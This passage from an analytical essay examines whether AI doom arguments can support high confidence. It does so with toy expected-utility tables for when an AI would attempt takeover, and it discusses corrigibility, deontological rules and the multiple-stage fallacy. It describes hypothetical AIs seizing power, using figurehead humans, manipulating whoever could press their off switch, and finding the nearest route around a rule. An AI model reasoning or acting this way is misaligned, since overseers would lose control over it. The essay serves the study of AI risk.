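- *inhibition*: how much she dislikes lying and stealing
- *failure aversion*: how much she wants to avoid getting caught

An AI that maximises expected utility can weigh a takeover in the same way. Let O be the value it places on obeying, S the value of a successful takeover and F the value of a failed one. Let c be the cost, by its own standards, of doing what a takeover involves, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If p is the chance of success, the AI attempts a takeover when

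pS + (1 − p)F − c > O

which means that p has to be greater than (O + c − F) / (S − F).

Suppose an AI values obeying at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. Attempting a takeover is better than obeying only if the chance of success is above 90%, because the AI would risk losing 90 to gain 10. For a second AI that values success at 1,000 but is otherwise the same, the threshold is 9%. Now suppose both AIs have a scruple that lowers the value of any attempt by 50, whether or not it succeeds. The first AI would need a 140% chance of success, so it would never try, but the second would need only 14%.

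| Agent | Obeying | Success | Failure | Scruple | Takeover pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Contented, with a scruple | 90 | 100 | 0 | 50 | Never |
| Contented, but people treat it badly | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Ambitious | 90 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| Ambitious, with a scruple | 90 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 14% |
| Ambitious, and dreads failure | 90 | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 55% |

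All six agents are equally consequentialist on the mechanism reading, because they use the same formula and differ only in what they put into it.

The familiar stories are about ambitious AIs. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, obeying will get it only a tiny fraction of what it could have with a planet's resources, so it should attempt takeover even at poor odds. A scruple of fixed size would hardly affect its choice, because the prize is so much larger. With some other goals, an AI can get nearly everything it wants by obeying. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many unintended motives could be this easy to satisfy. If an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score, for instance, the developers can give it the score. The post recommends doing so as long as the AI hasn't been caught behaving dangerously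 and the practice doesn't make it less useful or its motives more ambitious. In the example, raising the value of obeying from 90 to 99 means that takeover is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 99%.

People could also give an AI less reason to obey by treating it badly. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider this in a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI. One critic objected that conflicting goals and some desire for power don't have to lead to destruction, since countries have both and mostly don't destroy one another. The philosophers are sympathetic to this, but suggest that the danger would be greater if people kept destroying and replacing AI systems, took the products of their labour and frustrated most of their goals. They then ask how likely an AI is to seek power, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and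 how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. This is a sensible way to strengthen the case, but it adds a premise about bad treatment that consequentialist cognition doesn't imply. For their purposes, the argument also only has to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points, which is much less than a high-confidence doom argument would need.

An AI may be able to pursue its goals through trade, without obeying orders or seizing power violently. One sceptic has pointed out that an AI with legal rights could sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips, while a war would be costly, risky and unwelcome to other AIs. This makes violence less attractive, but people could still lose control, because AIs that peacefully came to own nearly everything might later decide that people use too many resources.

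### When takeover is easy

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for doom avoids most of these complications by assuming an AI so powerful that it can take over very easily and in a great many ways. Such an AI has little reason to worry about failing, and if one route involves something it is averse to, it can probably find another. It only needs to see some benefit in having taken over, compared with its best alternative.

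Suppose the chance of success is 99.9%. The contented agent expects 99.9 from a takeover and 90 from obedience, so it takes over. It would do the same if its developers had raised the value of obeying to 99. If a scruple subtracts 50 from the value of a takeover, the agent expects only 49.9 from it and still obeys. But if the agent can find a route to power that doesn't trigger the scruple, the penalty disappears and it takes over. AI safety researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem. When a rule blocks the best plan, a good search finds the closest plan that the rule doesn't cover. For example, an AI with a rule against lying might mislead people using only true statements.

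If takeover would be easy, the pessimist's case is therefore much stronger, just as it was in Tarsney's analysis when the AI had near-absolute power. But an AI may still prefer not to take over, however easy it would be. An agent that values obeying at 90 and a successful takeover at 40, because it would rather people stayed in charge, won't take over even when success is certain.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have this kind of advantage if AI progress were extremely fast, but he doesn't think it obvious. By the time it arrived, slightly weaker AIs would already have spent a lot of effort on computer security and on monitoring it, and rival companies' AIs would be improving quickly too. But this defence depends on AIs that might themselves go rogue, either together or one by one. Cappelen and colleagues add that countries deter one another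 because each can do the other serious damage, and people may not be able to seriously damage a superintelligence. If there were several superintelligences, those on our side might bargain for a share of the world's resources for us. The others might fight instead, though, or might find it easy to kill people even with other superintelligences opposing them.

Where takeover isn't easy, developers can reduce the risk by shaping what an AI wants, which Carlsmith calls *motivation control*, or what it can do, which he calls *option control*. Societies reduce crime in both ways, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Carlsmith thinks writers on alignment have concentrated too much on the extremes, either an AI we could trust with any amount of power or security that would hold however bad the AI's motives were.

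### Wanting two things at once

The agent that would rather people stayed in charge resembles the AI Byrnes proposes in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, which rates each plan both for how well it produces paperclips and for whether "the humans will remain in control". He suggested combining the two ratings with a weighted average "or something more complicated". A reader asked how exactly the AI should combine them, and whether it would still be useful if the concern for control weighed enough to keep it safe.

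Made-up ratings of three plans show why the method matters. An honest plan makes few paperclips and leaves people fully in charge, while an open takeover makes many and leaves people with no control. Under a figurehead plan, people keep their titles and sign the documents, but the AI makes every real decision.

| Plan | Paperclips | Control | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 20 | 100 | 60 | 2,000 |
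| Open takeover | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Figureheads | 1,000 | 5 | 502.5 | 5,000 |

If the AI averages its ratings, the rating for paperclips outweighs the one for human control. Multiplying them rules out the open takeover, but the figurehead plan wins. The AI could instead reject any plan that scores below 90 for control, which leaves only honest work. That is safe as long as the AI rates the figurehead plan correctly. If its concept of control is slightly off and it gives that plan a 95, the plan passes the cut-off, and a powerful search is good at finding plans that are overrated in this way.

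The same reader also objected that many small steps might each look acceptable but together leave people powerless, and that MIRI had worked on corrigibility for years, much more concretely than Byrnes, without finding a coherent version. Byrnes answered that MIRI was looking for a formula, whereas people are often guided by concepts that nobody can formalise. For example, "going to the football game" covers what someone does now, what will happen there and how they expect to feel afterwards, yet people guided by it still get to the stadium. He also objected to asking what would happen if someone optimised a preference hard enough. He argued that an agent optimises what it wants to, by methods it is willing to use, so an agent that wants people to stay in control does not want to find a way round their control.

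He has a point that an AI that values human control will try to avoid loopholes, while one that treats it as an obstacle will look for them. But this assumes that the AI's concept of control is right, or at least that the AI is cautious wherever the concept is unclear. Byrnes had already called this an important and hard open question.

Another commenter showed how easily a preference for human control can go wrong. Suppose an AI prefers that when someone presses its off switch, it turns off. If it also cares whether anyone presses the switch, it has a reason to manipulate the person who could press it. People want their own decision to cause the shutdown, but a preference about causes is harder to specify than one about which events occur together.

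Even a good mixture might not last. Byrnes admits that an AI could lose its concern for human control by accident. Further training on results could also weaken that concern, much as he describes developers trading niceness for competence. He offered the proposal as a reply to people who thought the whole approach was doomed, not as a finished plan, and he later commented that he had become somewhat more sceptical of this line of research. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he still says that writing code to give an AI good prosocial motives is an unsolved problem.

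### Virtues and rules

Developers who want a safer design can also give an AI a top-level aim other than an outcome. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, someone imagined an AI that tries to have certain virtues, such as being a good friend. It might plan a birthday party as carefully as any consequentialist, but it would do so because that is what a good friend does. The proposal is appealing because getting the aim slightly wrong might be less dangerous. An AI meant to maximise human flourishing might end up maximising something slightly different, and taking over the world might be the best way to do that. It is much less clear why an AI meant to be a loyal friend would try to take over the world if it ended up with a slightly odd version of loyalty.

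One commenter replied that this hides most of the difficulty. If developers knew how to make a powerful planner serve a virtue, they could probably use the same method to make it serve its users, and nobody has shown how to do either reliably. Another thought that virtue could itself be a reason for wanting power, as Mowshowitz had said in reply to Amodei. An AI that values equality might decide to acquire enough power to enforce it. The reply was that acting virtuously is different from maximising the total amount of virtue. An honest person wouldn't lie to get a job that would let them tell more truths later. It's unclear whether training would produce an AI that acts virtuously or one that maximises virtue, so training for virtue might avoid catastrophe but isn't guaranteed to.

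Rules have a similar problem, according to *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024). D'Alessandro argues that an AI that follows deontology could still be extremely dangerous, even if developers can give it whatever moral principles they choose. Deontology is the family of ethical theories on which some kinds of act are wrong even when they have good results. It seems well suited to a powerful AI because many of its defenders hold that harming someone is much worse than failing to benefit them.

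Suppose the AI counts each unit of harm ten times as heavily as a unit of benefit. A new person's life might contain 100 units of pleasure and 30 of pain, which most people would call a good life. The AI scores it at 100 − 300 = −200 and concludes that it is wrong to help create anyone. It then notices that people want its help settling other galaxies or producing digital minds, which would create an astronomical number of new beings. If its rule is to minimize its own future wrongs, it could decide to disable the roughly ten billion people who would make it help. If it must not commit any wrong along the way, it could still try to persuade a few powerful leaders that humanity should stop having children.

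The more violent version treats the AI's future wrongs as a quantity to minimise, which makes the AI a consequentialist about its own conduct. An AI that only refused each forbidden act as it came up would be no threat, although D'Alessandro expects developers would replace an AI that kept refusing. He doesn't think all moral training is unsafe. Common sense, doubt and social pressure keep most people from following a theory to this conclusion, but he argues that we can't count on these to restrain an AI.

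Adding a flat ban on killing people doesn't settle the matter either, because almost any action has some tiny chance of leading to a death. If the ban covers every such action, the AI can do almost nothing. If it covers only actions above some level of risk, the level is arbitrary and small risks add up. An AI that may take any action with less than a 1% chance of killing someone could take a thousand actions with a 0.1% chance each, which together have about a 63% chance of killing at least one person. The AI also needs a way to choose when every option breaks the rule, so that it would let a thousand people die rather than everyone. A rule against seeking power is difficult too because, as Carlsmith points out, an AI that runs a company can't be averse to every kind of power, only to the kinds that nobody intended it to have.

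### How wrong the goals have to be

Even if capable AI does pursue outcomes, a confident pessimist still has to establish four more things. The AI has to care about a future distant enough for power to be worth having. It must have no scruple, rule or competing desire strong enough to hold it back, or be able to get around any it has. It has to expect a good enough chance of success against people and other AIs. And it has to value a successful takeover more than continued obedience. A slight preference is enough if success is nearly certain, but if the odds are even and failure is worth nothing to the AI, a successful takeover has to be worth more than twice as much to it as obedience, so its goals have to be wrong by a large margin.

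Pessimists often say that a small mistake in an AI's goals is enough for catastrophe, and this can be true even where the calculation requires a large margin. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the best possible world according to slightly flawed long-term values would be nearly worthless to people. If so, an AI with those values might also see little value in the world people would choose. Two sets of values can then have very similar descriptions but score the same futures very differently. An AI that scores its own ideal future at 1,000 and ours at 90 is the ambitious agent, even if we would agree with it on almost every everyday question.

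But that follows only if the AI has long-term preferences of its own and pursues them as hard as it can. Carlsmith, who wrote the essay, thinks developers should mostly avoid giving AI such preferences and should aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue. He expects this approach to tolerate much more error. Image-recognition systems make some mistakes that no human would make but are still reliable enough to use. Similarly, a strange motive for refusing power would be good enough if it worked on every dangerous option the AI actually encountered. He admits that the nearest unblocked strategy remains a worry, and he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in AIs smarter than people.

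An image classifier can get a few pictures wrong without much harm, but a superintelligence that could take over easily might cause a catastrophe by going wrong just once. A pessimist who could show that takeover will be easy would therefore have to prove much less about the AI's goals and scruples. How easy takeover will be depends on how power is distributed when superintelligence arrives, and we can't infer that from the consequentialism premise.

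## How much confidence can the premise support?

Critics of instrumental convergence complain that pessimists argue for a weak thesis, that power is useful, and then rely on a strong one, that AI will seize it. The consequentialism premise is open to the same complaint. On the task reading, the premise is close to true by definition, because people judge a solution to a hard problem by whether it works, but this is almost no evidence about what an AI wants. On the sole-motive reading, where nothing limits how an AI pursues its preferences about the future, the premise would provide most of the support for a forecast of doom, but it is heavily disputed. A pessimist who defends the task reading and then forecasts with the sole-motive reading still has a gap in the argument, at step two instead of step four.

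Carlsmith raised an early form of this charge when Soares reviewed his 2021 report on power-seeking AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that any AI able to design a working molecular machine must be focusing its thinking on consequences, which he is happy to call planning. Carlsmith was sympathetic, but asked whether the planning that the task strictly requires is the kind that leads to power-seeking. Squirrels hide nuts for the winter without doing everything else that might help them survive it. Soares agreed that if there were a squirrel-like way to build world-saving technology, finding it should immediately be the top priority, but he didn't expect it to be feasible. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the premise an expectation about engineering, which is easier to doubt than a truth about planning.

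Rohin Shah made a similar point in a late 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. He accepted that plans with a very large impact require consequentialist reasoning, but said that such reasoning is scary only to the extent that it is aimed at a bad goal. Yudkowsky thought the optimists were the ones who kept changing what they meant. In his view, they imagine "an AGI that just helps humans" handing over complete recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. Shah answered that he had the same experience with stories of doom. He could picture a misaligned superintelligence gaining power, but nobody told him concretely how people had built it or why it was misaligned enough to cause extinction.

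Both complaints seem fair. Optimists should show that the AI that does the impressive work is also the safe one, and pessimists should show that whatever makes an AI capable of that work also makes it want to take over.

### Forgetting what kind of AI it is

In 2025 a critic of MIRI's *The Problem* put the charge in terms of probability. The critic called the mistake *diagnostic dilution*, which means replacing a specific description with a broader one that follows from it, and then reasoning from the broader one alone. For example, someone would be making this mistake if they concluded that a stranger probably has more than a million children because the answer is a whole number that fits in 32 bits of computer memory, and almost all such numbers are greater than a million. They would be ignoring the fact that the number is a count of children.

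The critic's main example was an AI that builds football stadiums. It has to make plans and deal with setbacks, so it is goal-oriented. Goal-oriented agents in general remove threats to their goals, so the stadium builder will probably remove people who threaten it. But if we imagine the AI building a stadium, we find a lot of scheduling and negotiation, and no need to eliminate anyone. The alarming conclusion comes from describing the AI more broadly, as a goal-oriented agent.

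To see how large the error can be, suppose there are 10,000 possible goal-oriented agents, and 100 of them are stadium builders that people might train.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium builders | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Other goal-oriented agents | 9,860 | 40 | 99.6% |
| All goal-oriented agents | 9,900 | 100 | 99% |

If all we know about an agent is that it is goal-oriented, we should put the chance of danger at 99%. If we know that it is one of the stadium builders, we should put the chance at 40%, even if we are also told that it is goal-oriented, because all the stadium builders are.

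One reader pointed out that the two figures can differ this much only if the specific group is a tiny part of the broader one. The table has only 100 safe agents, so if 5,000 agents were stadium builders, at least 4,900 of them, or 98%, would be dangerous. The reader thought AIs that complete long tasks are the standard example of goal-oriented agents, not a rare exception. The critic replied that nobody has specified the collection of imaginary agents behind instrumental convergence, and that the AIs that complete any particular list of real tasks would be a tiny part of it. The critic's argument is stronger, because a pessimist who wants to use the 99% has to explain why the AIs people train resemble a typical member of that collection.

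Another reader tried to do this by adding details about training. Developers might want an AI that builds stadiums legally and accidentally get one that builds them by any means, including threatening the mayor to get a permit. The AI might also have a goal with no natural end, such as maximising a stadium's income, and then taking over the world economy would help. The critic correctly objected that this assumes a goal when the original description mentioned only a task, but the argument is still an improvement because it is about what developers might get when they try to build this AI.

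The critic suggested two other ways to rescue MIRI's conclusion. People might train AIs to work under attack, which would teach them to deal with threats, though an AI that learned to resist hackers would not necessarily resist its owners. Or a smart AI with a few signs of goal-directedness might pick up the rest by generalising. The critic doubted the second idea and said that MIRI should include it in the argument if MIRI is relying on it.

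### The premise that nothing else matters more

A description of consequentialist AI can be accurate and still be a poor guide to the future if something else turns out to matter more, as happened with recursive self-improvement. A forecast of extinction therefore also needs Ngo's extra premise that nothing else will matter more. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that the possibility of another revolution in AI makes this premise harder to believe, even if nobody knows what the revolution will be. He said that someone who had known in 2008 that a surprise was coming should have been less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding AI risk.

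Yudkowsky replied that he already allowed for surprises when he told people to prepare for an unexpected "miracle", and he saw no reason to expect one in this particular place. He compared hoping for a revolution that happens to bring the benefits we need to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball is a 37. When Ngo asked how likely a miracle was to save us, Yudkowsky would say only that the chance was less than 10%, and that much of his pessimism here was about how unprepared people were to take advantage of one. So part of his confidence comes from a judgment about people, which he could not derive from any theory of consequentialism.

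He is right that a surprise could be bad as well as good, but uncertainty of either kind makes it harder to be nearly certain of doom. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the premise correctly describes the first superintelligence, and the chance of doom is 98% if it does and 40% if it doesn't. The total chance of doom is then 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 86%. For the total to reach 95%, doom would have to be about 83% likely even if the premise fails.

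### Multiplying the steps

All five steps of the doom argument have to be true for its conclusion to follow. If they are independent and we are 90% confident in each, we should be only 59% confident in all five. To be 95% confident in all of them, we need to be about 99% confident in each.

| Confidence in each step | Confidence in all five, if independent |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
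| 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% |

Taking step one for granted, as the "if" in the book's title does, helps only a little. Four steps at 90% give 66%.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used this kind of calculation in a review of the book. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, sets out the figures in his reply to the review. The blogger saw a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes it safe enough, a 70% chance that better methods work if ordinary training doesn't, a 60% chance that people catch and stop a misaligned AI if those fail too, and a 20% chance that the AI can't defeat humanity anyway. That leaves 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. (The blogger still considered this an insane risk to run.)

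Soares used the same method on a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument and got 77%, compared with Carlsmith's figure of about 5%. He gave an 85% chance that it becomes feasible to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070. If it does, his other two figures, both 95%, make catastrophe about 90% likely. When he quickly estimated the six premises of Carlsmith's longer version, he got 69%. He thought both totals were too low, partly because of how Carlsmith had divided up the argument.

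### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares suspected an error that Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64. After Trump had passed four of them, this reasoning implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

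Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that people make with such lists:

- They don't update enough on the earlier stages. Someone estimating Trump's chance at stage five should imagine a world in which he has already won four times, and in that world he is obviously a strong candidate.
- They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, so that some of the stages aren't necessary.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely.

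Harms points out that the same trick can make doom look likely. If we must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a 99% chance of surviving each year feels like a reasonable guess, the chance that it kills everyone is 63%.

Multiplication is still valid, because the probability of A, B and C is always P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), where each factor assumes that the earlier events have happened. Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds of reviving frozen bodies as an egregious example. Kaufman replied that his figures did assume the earlier events had happened, and that he knew of no other path that was nearly as likely. Another reader recalled that top performers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, used the method all the time.

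The fallacy is still a good reason not to rely on the 59%. Suppose the pessimists' general picture of AI has an 85% chance of being right, and all five steps are true if it is, while each step has a one-in-three chance of being true if it isn't. Each step is still 90% likely, as before, but all five are true about 85% of the time. But five steps together can't be more likely than the least likely of them, however closely they are connected. Someone who is 90% confident in the consequentialism premise can't be 95% confident in a conclusion that depends on it, unless there is another route to the same conclusion.

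Carlsmith told Soares that some arguments do have many separate parts. His example was the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then get hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. He said that if a common cause connects the parts of an argument, we should state it as a premise too. For AI doom, he thought the best candidate was something like "Eliezer is right about stuff". That premise could well connect the steps, but it changes the question from how minds work to how far we should trust one person's judgment.

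### Other routes to catastrophe

Pessimists do think there are many routes. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* lists several advantages AI could have over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which might be enough for it to outperform us quickly. This is a good reason to be more confident in step one, but it has no bearing on how the AI would choose its actions.

Soares makes the broadest argument of this kind in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He lists things that must go right for humanity to survive. For instance, researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the organisation that builds the AI has to tell real solutions from fake ones under enormous pressure. Because so many things could go wrong, he puts the chance of ruin above 90%.

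He anticipates the objection that this is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agrees that the items on his list are correlated, since a civilisation that solves one problem is more likely to solve the others. Adding items therefore can't lower our chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent people will be. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's response to Covid as evidence.

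But although the items on his list may be separate ways for people to fail, most of them lead to ruin only if an AI will turn on people unless they fix it. A commenter noted that the list also assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If we doubt either assumption, listing more things that people might get wrong doesn't resolve the doubt.

Harms mentions some routes to catastrophe that don't require an AI that wants power. A person could use an obedient AI to make a biological weapon, or people could gradually give up control to keep up with their competitors. These dangers add to the total risk and could make a forecast of catastrophe more reasonable, but they don't make the consequentialism premise more likely to be true.

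### A deep pattern or an untested theory?

Yudkowsky's preferred defence is that he is relying on a simple pattern he believes he has found in how minds work, not on a list of steps. In his view, minds weigh outcomes by value and likelihood and choose accordingly, and he expects a pattern that simple to hold in new cases. He told Ngo that the Apollo programme was strong evidence for it, because evolution trained humans to run around the savannah and they also went to the Moon.

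Ngo asked what the theory had correctly predicted in advance. He said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have, and that testing new predictions is about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions seem too obvious to count. For example, it predicts that if a regulation stops people from making money one way, they will look for a way around it. He also predicted that a large neural network that learns to solve many new problems will tend to assign weights to aspects of outcomes and to possible futures, and use those weights to choose between plans.

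That was a real prediction, and what Mazeika and colleagues found in larger language models fits it fairly well. But the prediction is only about how an AI makes trade-offs, not what it values. A network that weighed obedience very heavily would fit the prediction too.

Yudkowsky claimed less certainty for the theory than a physicist would claim for thermodynamics. If it were that kind of theory, he said, he would tell people they couldn't build a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who can guess which way is north but would be wrong to walk as confidently as someone with a detailed map. The comparison justifies acting on a best guess, but it does little to support a probability above 95%.

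Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, made Ngo's complaint much more harshly in November 2025. They wrote that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. They said that any friendly behaviour could hide a sinister motive, but that we don't believe a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone unless we have specific evidence.

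S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replied that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay added that logical arguments are a legitimate source of knowledge and that some failures may appear only in very capable systems.

These are good replies to anyone who thinks that today's friendly chatbots refute the pessimists. Suppose someone is 90% sure of doom and thinks today's AI has a 95% chance of behaving well if they are right and a 99% chance if they are wrong. When the AI behaves well, their confidence should fall only to 89.6%. But if good behaviour now is compatible with both views, it can't raise their confidence either, so the 90% needs other support. A logical argument can provide that support only if its premises are at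 least that likely to be true. S.K. also argued that nobody should build superintelligence even if the risk of genocide were only 20%, which is a strong reason for caution but doesn't show that the risk is 90%.

Harms says that he and the book's authors are pessimistic because they have spent many years looking for solutions and finding none. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as they are is probably making a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should make anyone extremely confident. Long experience of failure can be good evidence for the people who have it, but other readers can't check it in the same way. It also seems to be evidence mainly that alignment is hard, not that every capable mind is consequentialist.

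The complaint that the theory can't be tested applies less to the consequentialism premise than to instrumental convergence. No experiment on a language model could refute the observation that power is useful. But if models kept getting better at long tasks while becoming easier to stop and redirect, that would count against Soares's argument about such tasks, unless the models were just recognising the tests. Researchers can't yet check whether a superintelligence would have scruples strong enough to hold it back.

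Making the premise explicit also lets people assign each reading its own probability. A pessimist might be 99% sure of the task reading but only 70% sure that a superintelligence's preferences about the future will outweigh everything else it cares about. That pessimist can't use this argument to justify a 90% forecast of doom, and a critic would know to dispute the 70%.
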